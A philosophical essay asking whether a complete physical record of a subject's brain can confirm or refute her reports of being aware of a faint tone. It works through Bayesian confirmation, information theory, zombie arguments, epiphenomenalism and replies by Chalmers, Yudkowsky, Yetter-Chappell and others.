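# Can Observing a Mind Confirm or Refute Its Claims to Be Aware of Something?

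## The paradox and the terms it is stated in

The problem of other minds is how one person can know what another experiences, or whether the other experiences anything. Part of it concerns individual claims of awareness. People say they are aware of sounds, pains and colours, and doctors and psychologists treat these reports as evidence. Yet many philosophers hold that nothing an outsider could observe in the body or brain would settle whether such a claim is true. Each view is easy to accept by itself, but the two seem to contradict each other once one imagines an observer who misses nothing.

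Suppose Ann sits in a quiet room where a loudspeaker repeatedly plays the same tone, so faint that she is aware of it about half the time. A laboratory records every physical event in her brain and body. After one of the tones, Ann says, "I am aware of a faint tone." Can the laboratory tell from its recordings whether she is right?

Ann makes an awareness claim, which is a claim that a certain subject is aware of a certain thing. Somebody else could make the same claim about her. Her utterance is a report, an observable act in which a subject makes an awareness claim about itself. A button press would also be a report if Ann and the laboratory had agreed on its meaning. Her mind is an observable mind, because others can record all its physical or computational states. The record is the complete set of these observations. It includes the report, since the movements of Ann's tongue and the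 sound waves in the room are physical events too. No laboratory can make such a record of a human brain, but this idealisation rules out the answer that the observers haven't looked closely enough.

### What "aware" means

The word "aware" covers two relations, which Dretske distinguishes in *The Epistemology of Pain*. Awareness of a thing is sensory, while awareness of a fact is conceptual and amounts to knowing or believing something. Someone who sees an armadillo is aware of it, even if they don't know what armadillos are and so aren't aware that it is one. Dretske supposes that chickens feel pain and squawk because they feel it, but have no concept of pain and so no belief that they are in it. Adults with plenty of concepts can also be aware of a thing without being aware of the corresponding fact. For example, a woman looks at six rocks on a shelf, then looks away while somebody adds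 another. When she looks back, she sees all seven and so is aware of the additional rock, but she notices no difference and so isn't aware that there is one.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, draw on Dretske (1993) to distinguish awareness of a fact from awareness of a thing in three ways. First, awareness of a fact has a proposition as its content, while awareness of a thing has only the thing. Changing the description can test for this difference. If the third tree from the left is also the tallest in the garden, anyone who sees the third tree sees the tallest, but they can see that a tree is third from the left without seeing that it is the tallest. Second, only awareness of a fact requires concepts, so a cat can smell burning toast without having the concept of toast. Third, only awareness of a fact can be put directly into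 words. A person who smells the toast can shout "The toast is burning!" because she is aware that it is burning, but if she lacked the concept of toast, she could not say what she smelled.

Ann claims to be aware of a thing, the tone. To make that claim aloud, she has to take it for a tone and believe that she is aware of it, which takes more than just being aware of it. Her report can fail to match her awareness at either step. She might hear the tone and take it for the hum of the lights, or expect it so strongly that she believes she hears it when she doesn't. So nobody should expect her reports to be right every time, even if she is perfectly honest.

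The loudspeaker in the example always plays a real tone, so that the only open question is whether Ann is aware of it. On the account Dretske favours, someone who hallucinates a talking white rabbit is aware of certain colours, shapes and sounds, which she experiences something as having, but not of a rabbit or any mental picture of one. Likewise, if the loudspeaker were silent and Ann hallucinated a tone, her claim would be false about a tone in the room but perhaps true about a tonal quality.

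A second ambiguity is between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which Block (1996) warns against confusing in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or hearing a faint tone. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, action and report. Block compares the two concepts with those of water and H2O, which are different concepts of the same substance. Phenomenal and access consciousness may likewise turn out to be one thing in the brain, so distinguishing them does not commit anyone to an extra ingredient.

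If "aware" meant only access, Ann's case would hold no paradox. A complete record would show whether information about the tone reached the systems that control her reasoning and speech, though this is hard to determine in practice. The paradox concerns phenomenal consciousness, which Dretske's notion of awareness of a thing includes. As Giustina and Kriegel explain, he held that anyone who is aware of a thing is thereby in a conscious state. "Aware of a tone" has that sense from here on.

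In this literature, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no phenomenal consciousness. Ann's zombie twin would say "I am aware of a faint tone" at the same moment she does, and would leave the same record down to the last ion. According to the zombie argument, a world of such beings is possible, and physicalism (the view that everything about us is physical) is therefore false. *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness* (Perry 2001) defends a form of physicalism against this argument. The definition of a zombie does not assume that the argument succeeds or fails.

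### What would count as confirming the claim

"Confirm" can mean to prove or to support, and the weaker sense is the useful one here. Maher's *Confirmation Theory* (2005) explains that many theorists say evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis is more probable given the evidence than without it. In the matching sense, evidence refutes a hypothesis when it lowers the hypothesis's probability, although in everyday English to refute a claim is to show it false, which is stronger. Hawthorne's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* describes how this works through likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and evidence favours the hypothesis that made it more probable.

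Confirmation in this sense can leave a hypothesis improbable. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes the overall support for a hypothesis, which is its probability given all the evidence, from the incremental support that a piece of evidence adds. Suppose Ann were aware of the tone on only one occasion in a hundred, and reported it on 90% of those occasions and 10% of the others. Her report would confirm the claim that she was aware, raising its probability from 0.01 to about 0.08, but the claim would still very probably be false.

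### The four premises

The paradox needs three premises, and a fourth explains why people find the third attractive.

- The reliability premise: reports of awareness are often reliable, in the sense that they are commoner when the subject is aware than when she is not.
- The observability premise: if reports are evidence of awareness, the record that contains them is at least as good evidence.
- The untestability premise: the record cannot confirm or refute an awareness claim.
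- The intermediary premise: being aware of a thing depends on an intermediary, an inner item between the thing and the report, that the record does not show.

Research on consciousness depends heavily on the reliability premise. Kozuch (2015), in *The Received Method for Ruling Out Brain Areas from Being NCC*, writes that we can discover what a subject experiences only through report. (NCC stands for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain areas or processes most closely tied to experience.) Many people hold that science may admit only public data, and experience seems private. Kozuch notes that researchers have broadly agreed to use reports as the public evidence.

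Giustina and Kriegel set out two arguments that people report their experience badly, both from a 2008 paper by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The first is that if introspection were reliable, people could form detailed and correct judgements about their current experience, but in many cases, especially of emotion and vision, they are unsure or wrong. The second is that philosophers who introspect with great care still disagree about whether conscious thought has a feel of its own. Giustina and Kriegel answer that both arguments apply only to introspection of facts (noticing that one is hungry) and not to introspection of things (being aware of the hunger itself). This answer is of limited use to Ann's observers because, on Giustina and Kriegel's own account, only introspection of facts goes directly into words, so both arguments apply to every report the observers hear.

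The reliability premise is hard to refute because it claims so little. Schwitzgebel's cases concern difficult questions about the detail and nature of experience, whereas Ann only answers yes or no about a tone. The premise would be true even if she reported the tone 60% of the time when she was aware of it and 50% of the time when she was not.

The untestability premise has a different source. *Locating Consciousness*, an essay on where in the world experience is to be found, argues that if pain were open to public view, people would know whether a hooked fish suffers. On its account, anyone who looks into a brain, at any magnification, will find the neural correlates of pain but not the pain itself. Georgiev goes further in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*, claiming that physical devices cannot measure conscious experiences and that nobody can communicate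 their qualitative nature to others in classical bits.

### Deriving the conflict

The following derivation is a reconstruction that uses invented numbers. The works named so far do not present the argument in this form.

Let $A$ be the hypothesis that Ann is aware of the tone on a given occasion, $R$ her report that she is, and $X$ the record. She is aware half the time, so $P(A)=0.5$. Let her report the tone on 90% of the occasions when she is aware of it and on 10% of the occasions when she is not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she is aware, given that she says so:

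$$P(A\mid R)=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9$$

The report raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, so it confirms her claim by the definition above. If she stays silent, the probability falls to 0.1, and her silence refutes the claim in the weak sense.

Information theory measures the same gain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Before Ann speaks, the uncertainty about her awareness is exactly one bit. Once an observer learns whether she reported the tone, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

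$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between her awareness and her report, written $I(A;R)$.

Now bring in the record. The report is part of it, so anyone who has the record can read the report off. A theorem, the data-processing inequality, covers this situation: processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Picking one sentence out of the record and throwing the rest away is a kind of processing. Hence

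$$I(A;X)\ \ge\ I(A;R)\approx 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

The observability premise is that if the report is evidence of awareness, the record is at least as informative. Together with the reliability premise, this implies that the record carries information about whether Ann is aware.

One can reach the same result without logarithms. The probability of awareness given the report is an average of its probabilities given each of the possible records $x$ that contain the report, weighted by how often each occurs:

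$$P(A\mid R)=\sum_{x} P(A\mid x)\,P(x\mid R)$$

If no record makes any difference, so that $P(A\mid x)=0.5$ for all of them, then the average is also 0.5. But the report was supposed to raise the probability to 0.9, so $P(A\mid x)$ must be 0.9 or higher for at least one record that contains the report.

The word "average" matters because a particular record can support Ann's claim less than her report alone does. For example, the recordings might include signs that she had decided on the sentence before the tone began. Suppose that three quarters of her reports come with a certain pattern in the auditory cortex, and that she is aware of the tone on 98% of those occasions and on 66% of the occasions when she reports without the pattern. Her reports are still right 90% of the time overall. Observers who can see the pattern have about 0.60 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for those who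 only hear her speak, but they trust her less when the pattern is absent. So the observability premise is about the record as a source of evidence over many occasions, and it allows the rest of the record to count against her on some of them.

### Three readings of the untestability premise

Whether there is a contradiction depends on what "cannot confirm or refute" means. Three claims go under that description, and people slide between them.

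The mildest reading is the no-entailment reading, on which no record logically guarantees that Ann is aware. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible must accept it, since Ann's zombie twin has the same record but no awareness. Physicalists dispute it. The derivation does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that the probability that Ann is aware change, not that it reach 1. Ordinary science also relies on evidence that confirms without entailing. Maher begins from the fact that observations never logically imply predictions about the future or unrestricted generalisations, yet they confirm both.

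The possibility of zombies limits how confident a report can make an observer, but reports still count as evidence. Suppose an observer gives probability $z$ to the hypothesis that everybody is a zombie and that all records are just as they would otherwise have been. The probability that Ann is aware of the tone is then $0.5(1-z)$ before she speaks and $0.9(1-z)$ after she reports it. Even if $z$ is one half, her report raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.45. No report can raise it above $1-z$, because $z$ stays the same when both hypotheses predict the same records. So the record can confirm that Ann is aware of this tone without confirming that anybody is conscious at all, even though the first implies the second. This is an ordinary feature of confirmation as a rise in probability, since evidence can make a hypothesis more probable without changing the probability of some of its consequences.

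A second and more troublesome version, the no-calibration reading, is that no observation determines how reliable reports are. The figures of 90% and 10% were assumed. To measure them, the laboratory would have to sort Ann's occasions into those on which she was aware and those on which she was not, then count the reports in each group. But its only evidence about her awareness is her reports and brain measurements whose meaning it learned from reports, so the sorting would already depend on how reliable reports are, which is what the laboratory is trying to measure.

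The frequency of Ann's reports does not determine how likely they are to be true. Suppose the laboratory finds that she reports the tone half the time. She might be aware of it half the time, and report it on 90% of those occasions and 10% of the rest. She might be aware of it half the time but report it at random, on 50% of occasions whether or not she is aware of it. Or she might be aware of it only a fifth of the time, and report it on 90% of those occasions and 40% of the rest. All three cases predict the same frequency of reports, but the probability that a given report is true is 0.9 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.36 in the third. We cannot tell them apart by collecting more observations of the same kind unless we add an assumption.

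Ann cannot easily break the circle herself, because any checking she does reaches the laboratory as further reports. Dretske's *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* raises a further problem about how Ann herself knows that she hears the tone. The tone has the same pitch and loudness whether or not she hears it, so nothing about it indicates to her that she is aware of it. In general, Dretske writes, nothing a person is aware of indicates to her that she is aware of it. He does not doubt that people know they are not zombies, but he asks how they know it.

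The no-calibration reading is consistent with the reliability premise, but it calls into question anyone's right to assert that premise. Ann's reports could be right nine times in ten even if nobody could ever show it, just as a sealed thermometer could be accurate. An observer who says "reports are reliable, so the record is evidence" must still explain how he found out that they are reliable.

The strongest claim, the no-evidence reading, is that no record changes the probability of an awareness claim. This reading does contradict the reliability premise. If $P(A\mid x)=P(A)$ for every record, then $P(A\mid R)=P(A)$, Ann is as likely to give the report when she is aware as when she is not, and $I(A;R)=0$. Because the report is part of the record, it is inconsistent to hold that reports are evidence of awareness but the record is not.

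The sources of the untestability premise mostly do not support anything so strong. *Locating Consciousness* states that nobody sees pain in a brain, which is a point about direct observation. Nobody sees a magnetic field either, but iron filings still make it more probable that one is there. Georgiev's remark about bits concerns the qualitative nature of an experience, in this case what the tone is like for Ann. The 0.53 bits in her report are about whether she is aware of the tone, and she could convey them without conveying anything about how it sounds to her.

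Kozuch describes a restricted case in which the evidence does drop to zero. Cells in the primary visual cortex, where most visual information first enters the cortex, follow colours that flicker too fast for people to notice. Subjects report seeing one steady colour. Since the flicker is missing from their reports, a common inference is that activity in this area is not part of the basis of their experience. Yet subjects would also report one steady colour if they experienced the flicker but could not access that experience. If the content of this area is inaccessible, we should expect it to be missing from reports whether or not it is conscious, so its absence is not evidence either way.

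The case depends on experience without access being possible. *Methodological Puzzle of Consciousness* describes the question of whether it is possible as a severe methodological puzzle for any science of consciousness. The case also concerns denials. When Ann says that she is aware of the tone, the content has plainly reached her speech, so Kozuch's argument doesn't apply. Her "yes" may therefore confirm an awareness claim more securely than her "no" refutes one.

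### Balmer's version

*The consciousness science paradox* (Balmer, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Keele University, states much the same paradox. Balmer defends two claims that appear to contradict each other: that we should be able to identify consciousness by ordinary scientific observation, and that we cannot identify it empirically. He supports the first largely by arguing that our ability to report conscious experiences reliably is hard to explain. He supports the second by arguing that we cannot use scientific evidence to determine whether claims about consciousness are true without making a priori assumptions, and that these assumptions undermine the prospect of a scientific approach.

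In the terms used for Ann, Balmer's first claim relies on both the reliability and observability premises. The second is a form of the untestability premise. It best fits the no-calibration reading because, under that wording, evidence would bear on the claims for someone who had already made the right assumptions. If Balmer means this, his two claims are formally consistent, but they still leave science in a bad position, like that of the laboratory that trusts Ann's 90% figure and cannot say where it got it.

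Balmer also surveys various positions in the philosophy of science and the philosophy of mind, and concludes that none avoids the problem without running into similar difficulties. This is a strong claim, because a single position that avoided the problem without such difficulties would refute it. Balmer ends by diagnosing the problem's philosophical roots.

### The hidden item, and the ways out

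The intermediary premise is where many people's sense of untestability seems to come from. One pictures the tone arriving at Ann's ear, then a private appearance of the tone somewhere within her, then her words about the appearance. Observers have the first and the last. If awareness consists in the middle item, and the middle item is not in the record, it is natural to conclude that they can never tell. (Kozuch uses the word "intermediary" for the report itself, which stands between the subject's experience and the scientist. Here it always means the inner item.)

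How far the hidden item escapes testing depends on how it is connected to the rest of Ann. If it helps to cause her report, then something happens in her brain or throat that would not have happened without it, and that effect is in the record even if the item is not. If her brain produces the item according to some regular law but the item then does nothing, the record is still evidence for it, as a falling barometer is evidence for a storm although neither causes the other. This second arrangement runs into what philosophers call the paradox of phenomenal judgement, which *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* describes as the problem of how a judgement about an experience can be justified if the experience played no part in forming it. The no-evidence reading holds only if the item comes and goes with no regular connection to anything physical. In that case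 Ann's report is as likely without the item as with it, so the reliability premise is false.

So no arrangement of the hidden item makes awareness claims immune to evidence while leaving reports reliable. The item does support the no-calibration reading. If what makes Ann aware never appears among the data, researchers can never check a report against it, and they have to get their error rates another way or do without them.

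Dretske rejects the picture at the start. When you watch the Olympics on television, he says, you see the athletes by seeing images on the screen. Watching your son do somersaults in the living room is different. Your perception of him may well involve representations in your head, but you see him because they occur in you, and you need not be aware of them. Such representations are brain states, so they are in the observers' record, whereas the intermediary premise requires something that is missing from it.

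Denying the intermediary is one way out among several, and they give up different things.

| Reply | What it denies | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness is a direct relation between Ann and the tone | The intermediary premise | Reliability and observability; the no-calibration reading may survive |
| Awareness is identical with a state that observation can find | Untestability in all three readings, and with it the hidden intermediary | Reliability and observability |
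| Phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to, because introspection misrepresents the mind (illusionism) | Reliability, for reports of phenomenal consciousness; also the hidden intermediary | Reliability of the same words as reports of access |
| Observers can estimate the error rates of reports without checking awareness directly | The no-calibration reading | The no-entailment reading, and possibly an intermediary |
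| Reports have no bearing on phenomenal consciousness | Reliability | Untestability at full strength |

None of these replies rejects the observability premise. The premise follows from probability theory because Ann's report is in the record. To reject it, an opponent would have to say that Ann's words support her claim in some way that has nothing to do with probability. The opponent might argue that a hearer who trusts Ann takes her word for it, while someone reading a recording does not take anybody's word. But the laboratory staff also have her sentence, and they are as free to believe her as anyone else in the room.

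## Why a reliable report seems to need an awareness that shows

Suppose Ann's reports are right nine times in ten. Such a close match between her words and her awareness needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that she says she is aware of the tone because she is. In that case her awareness shows in the record, since it helped cause the report. But the record also contains a complete chain of physical causes leading to the report, and someone could follow that whole chain without asking what the tone was like for her.

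### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about conscious experience, such as Ann's judgement that she is aware of a tone. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that these judgements create a paradox for people who, like him, think consciousness is something beyond the physical. Maung quotes the argument and examines ways to resolve the paradox in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*.

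The argument starts from the causes of behaviour. *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm also moves because motor neurons released neurotransmitters that made her muscles contract. Ann's sentence has a similar chain of physical causes, from her eardrum through her auditory cortex to her tongue and throat. If these physical events are enough to produce the sentence, her experience of the tone isn't needed to cause it.

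Ann's zombie twin says the same words. She has no awareness, so her words must have a physical or functional explanation. That explanation fits Ann equally well, because her brain is doing the same things. Chalmers then extends the argument from words to judgements. He thinks cognitive science should be able to explain, by its usual methods, why people judge that they are conscious. So Ann's experience seems irrelevant both to what she says about it and to what she thinks about it.

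Anyone who thinks that Ann's awareness just is an event in her brain can reject the argument's twin as impossible. The paradox is most pressing for epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states cause experiences, which are non-physical and have no physical effects. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, illustrates the view with a mosquito bite. Your brain state makes you feel an itch and also makes you scratch, but the itch itself doesn't move your hand.

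Yetter-Chappell defends epiphenomenalism, and she begins by setting out the case against it, following a later paper by Chalmers. Her example is a belief about how itching feels. With Ann's belief in its place, the argument is:

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, Ann has a zombie twin in another possible world.
2. The same processes occur in the twin's brain and produce the same words.
3. So the twin has the same belief about her experience as Ann, and the same mechanism formed it.
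4. The twin's belief is false, and it is also unjustified.
5. If the same mechanism formed both beliefs and the twin's is unjustified, then so is Ann's.
6. So if epiphenomenalism is true, Ann's belief about her own experience is unjustified.
7. But her belief clearly is justified.
8. So epiphenomenalism is false.

The argument allows that Ann's belief is true but questions whether she is justified in holding it. Maung explains the difference with a thirsty man in a desert who believes, out of wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. There is, but he is right by luck. If he had seen water there on an earlier visit, the water would have helped to produce his belief, and he would have had evidence for it. If Ann's experience does nothing to produce her belief, she seems no more justified than the man who only wished for water.

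That comparison is a little unfair to Ann. Wishful thinking produces a belief in water whether or not there is any, so a man who relied on it would usually be wrong. Ann's judgements might match her experiences almost every time, even if the experiences don't cause them. For the same reason, step 5 is weaker than it looks. A barometer on Earth helps predict storms, but an identical one would be useless for that on a planet where low pressure never brings a storm. Similarly, Ann's zombie twin lives in a world without the laws that connect brain states with experience, so the mechanism they share could be unreliable there and reliable here. This doesn't yet give Ann any reason to think that she lives in the world with the laws.

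### What a zombie would say

Chalmers recognized what the argument implied but kept his dualism. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, argues that Chalmers should have given up dualism, or at least its epiphenomenalist form.

People can turn their attention to their own awareness and then say aloud, "I am aware that I am aware." Whatever part of them composes that sentence has apparently detected the awareness, so the awareness seems to affect what they say. Yudkowsky suggests that zombies are easy to imagine because people picture consciousness as a silent listener to their thoughts, which could go missing without any change in behaviour. He compares this to deciding that a black box left by aliens has no effects because you can't get it to boil water or turn lead into gold, while forgetting that you can see it. If the aliens had also left a box that truly had no effects, you would not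 know it was there.

Chalmers's answer, in the 1996 book, is that having an experience justifies a person's belief in it. He accepts that his brain may lack this justification, but he thinks he is more than his brain. Yudkowsky replies that Chalmers put this answer in a physical book, and that zombie Chalmers wrote the same book. Yudkowsky concludes that a purely physical part of Chalmers, which he calls the "outer Chalmers", writes about consciousness for reasons unconnected with consciousness. He calls it a miracle that what this part writes is true in our world, and argues that such an unexplained match makes a theory less probable. By this standard, even an immaterial soul that moves the body does better than epiphenomenalism, though Yudkowsky doesn't believe in souls.

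"Miracle" somewhat overstates the case. Epiphenomenalists believe that experiences are attached to brain states by what philosophers call bridging laws. One set of these laws could account for all of Ann's true reports, without a new coincidence each time she speaks. But one large coincidence remains. The laws might have attached the experience of a tone to the brain state that makes Ann say "silence", and she would have gone on talking exactly as she does. Epiphenomenalism doesn't explain why the laws instead give her experiences that match her reports.

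Yudkowsky also finds it hard to believe that creatures without experience would discuss it, unless something had arranged for them to imitate people who have it. Alexander (2025), in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, thinks they would. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He supposes only that the creatures have human abilities and no experience, and tries to work out what they would say, rather than making such talk part of the definition of a zombie.

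Such creatures could report only some of what goes on in them. For example, they might read "PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME" and report only one "the", because only the corrected sentence reached the part that controls speech. Alexander then imagines one of them looking at a rose, calling it red, and explaining how it knows. It couldn't describe the pigments in its eyes, since most humans know nothing about those. It also wouldn't say that its mouth just moved, because humans can tell a deliberate remark from a spasm. So it would have to say that it received some visual information and found red in it.

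Alexander concludes that this information must be laid out in space, like a picture, rather than described in words. The creature could draw the rose with the right number of petals and the right bend in the stem, and it would take a novella to convey that much verbally. The colours can't be coded as numbers, since no human could recognise the scene from a grid of numerical colour codes in a tenth of a second. Each point must therefore strike the creature immediately as having its colour, in a way that it can't break down further. Alexander asks how a creature that said so would differ from a person who talks about the mysterious redness of red.

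The derivation explains convincingly why a zombie would find its colours hard to describe, but less convincingly why it would go on to say that there is something it is like to see them. It might just say, "It's red, and I can't tell you how I know." Alexander admits that the argument confuses him. He thinks it helps epiphenomenalism, because it shows how people could come to talk about qualia without qualia causing the talk, but he adds that it would still be a baffling coincidence if those people also had qualia.

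If Alexander is right, people's talk about experience is weak evidence that anyone has it, because creatures without experience would talk in much the same way. But Ann's "yes" can still confirm to her observers that she is aware of this particular tone, as the earlier calculation with zombies showed.

### Three things reliability might require

Yudkowsky's black boxes suggest that nobody can have evidence of a thing that has no effects. That is too strong, since a falling barometer is evidence of a storm that has no effect on it. Low pressure causes both. So it's worth asking what kind of connection a reliable report needs. There are at least three candidates:

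- Causation: Ann's awareness causes her report.
- Difference-making: if Ann had not been aware of the tone, she would not have reported it.
- Accompaniment: Ann reports the tone more often when she is aware of it than when she isn't.

The reliability premise claims only that awareness accompanies the report, not that it causes it. Accompaniment could be enough. Suppose that a brain state $B$ occurs on half of the occasions when the tone plays and that, by a law of nature, Ann is aware of the tone exactly when $B$ occurs. Suppose also that $B$ leads her to report the tone 90% of the time, and that she reports it on 10% of the occasions without $B$. Her awareness causes nothing here, but the probability that she is aware, given her report, is still 0.9.

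The story also shows how the observability premise works. Observers who find $B$ in the record, and who know the law, can be certain that Ann is aware. Her report then tells them nothing more:

$$P(A\mid B,R)=P(A\mid B)=1$$

A meteorologist with a complete map of air pressure doesn't need the barometer either. In both cases the observer knows the common cause, which is better evidence than one of its effects. Here the record provides a full bit of information about Ann's awareness, and her report alone provides about half a bit. So the record can be better evidence of her awareness than her word is, even if awareness has no effects. But the observers need to know the law, and the story leaves out how they learned it.

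Difference-making is harder to judge. If the storm had not come, the barometer would probably still have fallen, because the wind could have changed after the fall and carried the storm elsewhere. Ann's case has no such interval between cause and effect, because the law makes awareness come with $B$. To imagine her unaware, we have to remove $B$ or suspend the law. If we remove $B$, she probably stays silent, but if we suspend the law and leave her brain alone, we get the zombie twin, who speaks up as before.

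Philosophers usually settle such questions by asking which change departs less from how things actually are. A dualist can argue that a few neurons failing to fire is a smaller change than a new law of nature. If so, Ann would not have reported the tone if she had not been aware of it. The mere possibility of her twin doesn't show otherwise, just as the possibility of surviving a jump from an aeroplane without a parachute doesn't show that you would survive if you jumped.

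Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, holds that one event causes a later one if the later one would not have happened without it. A dualist who accepts this principle, and who agrees that Ann would have kept quiet without her awareness, should say that her awareness causes her report, and so give up epiphenomenalism. Kroedel finds this result straightforward for non-reductive physicalists, who think that mental events are distinct from physical ones but must occur when the right physical ones do. He calls it less straightforward but manageable for dualists, who need further assumptions.

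People who think of causing as a kind of pushing will object that $B$ did all the pushing, so awareness isn't a cause. Kroedel acknowledges that his principle also counts some other questionable things as causes. But the numbers are the same whichever side is right about the word "cause".

| Case | Causation | Difference-making | Accompaniment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm, with a falling barometer as the report | No | No, if something stops the storm after the barometer falls | Yes |
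| Ann, if her awareness acts on her brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann, if $B$ causes her report and brings awareness by law | No for an epiphenomenalist, yes on Kroedel's principle | Yes if we keep the law, no if we keep her brain as it is | Yes |
| Ann, if her awareness has no regular connection with anything physical | No | No | No |

Causation has an advantage that the table leaves out. If Ann speaks because she is aware, that explains why her awareness and her report go together. But a non-physical experience would then have to change what some neuron did, and the record would contain an event that its physical causes don't account for. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness acts through quantum events in the brain, and they predicted that neurons would protect those events from disturbance. Yudkowsky expects them to be wrong, but he credits them for risking a theory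 that can fail. An epiphenomenalist avoids that risk but has to find some other way to explain how people know about their experiences.

### Beliefs made partly of experience

One way is to deny that Ann and her twin believe the same thing. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) prepares for this by distinguishing several concepts that a person can use to think about the same experience. His example is the experience of red, but the distinctions also apply to Ann's experience of the tone. She can think of its quality as the one that faint tones usually cause in people around her, or as the one they usually cause in her. She can also think of it as "this quality", meaning whatever quality she is now attending to. Finally, she can think of it directly, in terms of what it is like, using what Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept.

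Chalmers argues that a pure concept is different from the others because it can be part of a discovery. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees red, she learns that red things cause experiences of such-and-such a quality in people. If "such-and-such" only meant "whatever quality red things cause in people", she would have learned nothing. Chalmers draws a parallel with Jack, whose friend Jill shows him her favourite shape. When Jack sees it, his thought "this shape is a circle" is more informative than "this shape is this shape".

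According to Chalmers, the experience itself is part of the content of this kind of direct belief. The twin has no experience of the tone, so she can't have the belief, and step 3 of the argument fails. Yetter-Chappell compares this to thinking about a song by humming it. If someone says "I wish I knew the name of the song that goes like this" and hums a few bars, a piece of the song is part of what they express. In the same way, Ann's experience is part of her thought about it. She doesn't need a causal signal from the experience because she is already using it to think about it.

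Robert Kirk, another philosopher, objects that this takes for granted what an epiphenomenalist has to explain, which is how a person can have access to an experience that has no effects. Ann can't use someone else's pain as part of her thought, so the epiphenomenalist has to say why she can use her own. Kirk considers the suggestion that her brain causes her experiences and that they share the structure of its activity. He then imagines that her brain also produces tiny electrical currents with the same structure and no effects. Ann would know nothing about these currents, and Kirk sees nothing about inert experiences that would make them any easier for her to know about.

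Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk has combined a dualist's view of experience with a physicalist's view of the person who has it. If Ann were only a body, an inert experience would be cut off from her. But Yetter-Chappell thinks a dualist should be one "all the way down", and hold that Ann, her beliefs and her acts of noticing all consist at least partly of experiences. When she notices the tone, her experience of it is part of the noticing, and the noticing is part of her. On this view her twin has no beliefs, only the brain activity that underlies beliefs in Ann.

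She argues that the currents don't become part of Ann in this way because currents, unlike experiences, can exist without belonging to anyone. Defining a larger object made up of Ann's mind and the currents wouldn't help Kirk either. One can just as well define an object made up of her mind and the Eiffel Tower, and that object would know nothing about the Tower's girders.

The answer depends heavily on the bridging laws. Anthony Rudd has asked how separate experiences could form a single mind if none of them affects any other. Yetter-Chappell suggests that the laws apply to the brain as a whole and so produce a unified experience from the start, though she acknowledges that the details need more work. She also accepts that experiences don't cause beliefs about them, and that the truth of dualism doesn't cause anyone to believe it. She doesn't think this rules out knowledge. In her view,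 we can learn how a thing behaves from causes and effects, but to know what pleasure is in itself, we need the pleasure to be present in our minds.

If Yetter-Chappell is right, Ann knows something that her twin doesn't. The laboratory staff learn much less, because they hear the same sentence from both. Chalmers notes that pure phenomenal concepts are hard to put into words, since ordinary words tend to express other concepts. So when Ann says "a faint tone", her sentence may not express the part of her belief that contains the experience. And if her belief consists only of experience, as Yetter-Chappell is inclined to think, then the belief, like the experience, is inert and doesn't cause the sentence. Her brain produces the words, and the staff have to rely on the bridging laws to infer her belief from them.

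Chalmers's distinctions also show how reports can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a man's experiences of red and green have been swapped since birth. If "a red experience" means the kind that red things usually cause in his community, he is mistaken whenever he says he is having one. Chalmers cites an argument by Martine Nida-Rümelin that a small fraction of people may be like this. But such errors concern which quality a person experiences, and the man is still right that he is seeing something.

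Physicalists can also hold that experiences are parts of beliefs. Yetter-Chappell cites two physicalists, Katalin Balog and David Papineau, among those who defend this view. On their version, the experience inside Ann's belief is a physical state, so the record contains it. The laboratory still has to work out which recorded state is the experience, but it doesn't have to infer anything outside the record.

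### Acquaintance and quotation

Maung considers three responses to the paradox. The first is that the judgement "I am conscious" needs no justification because all knowing and doubting already presuppose consciousness, an idea he finds in Descartes and Kant. The second is that experience does affect the brain, as Avshalom Elitzur said in 1989. Maung calls this a legitimate solution but sets it aside because he wants to address the problem in its hardest form. He prefers the third response, which is that people are acquainted with their experiences, meaning they are aware of them directly, without inference. He holds that this acquaintance justifies their judgements even though it isn't a causal relation.

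The appeal to presupposition wouldn't help much with the tone. It might give Ann the right to be sure that she is conscious, but she could be fully conscious and still not hear the tone. Acquaintance is more promising because it applies to particular experiences.

To explain how it could justify anything, Maung turns to an account by Brie Gertler. When you point at a house and think "that house", the house helps cause your judgement. When you attend to your own experience and think "this experience", the judgement contains the experience, much as a sentence can contain a phrase in quotation marks. Causes and effects have to be separate events, and a part isn't separate from the whole that contains it, so the relation isn't causal. The experience still helps explain the judgement, because a judgement with that content couldn't exist without it. Maung concludes that, unlike the thirsty man's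 belief, the judgement isn't true by luck.

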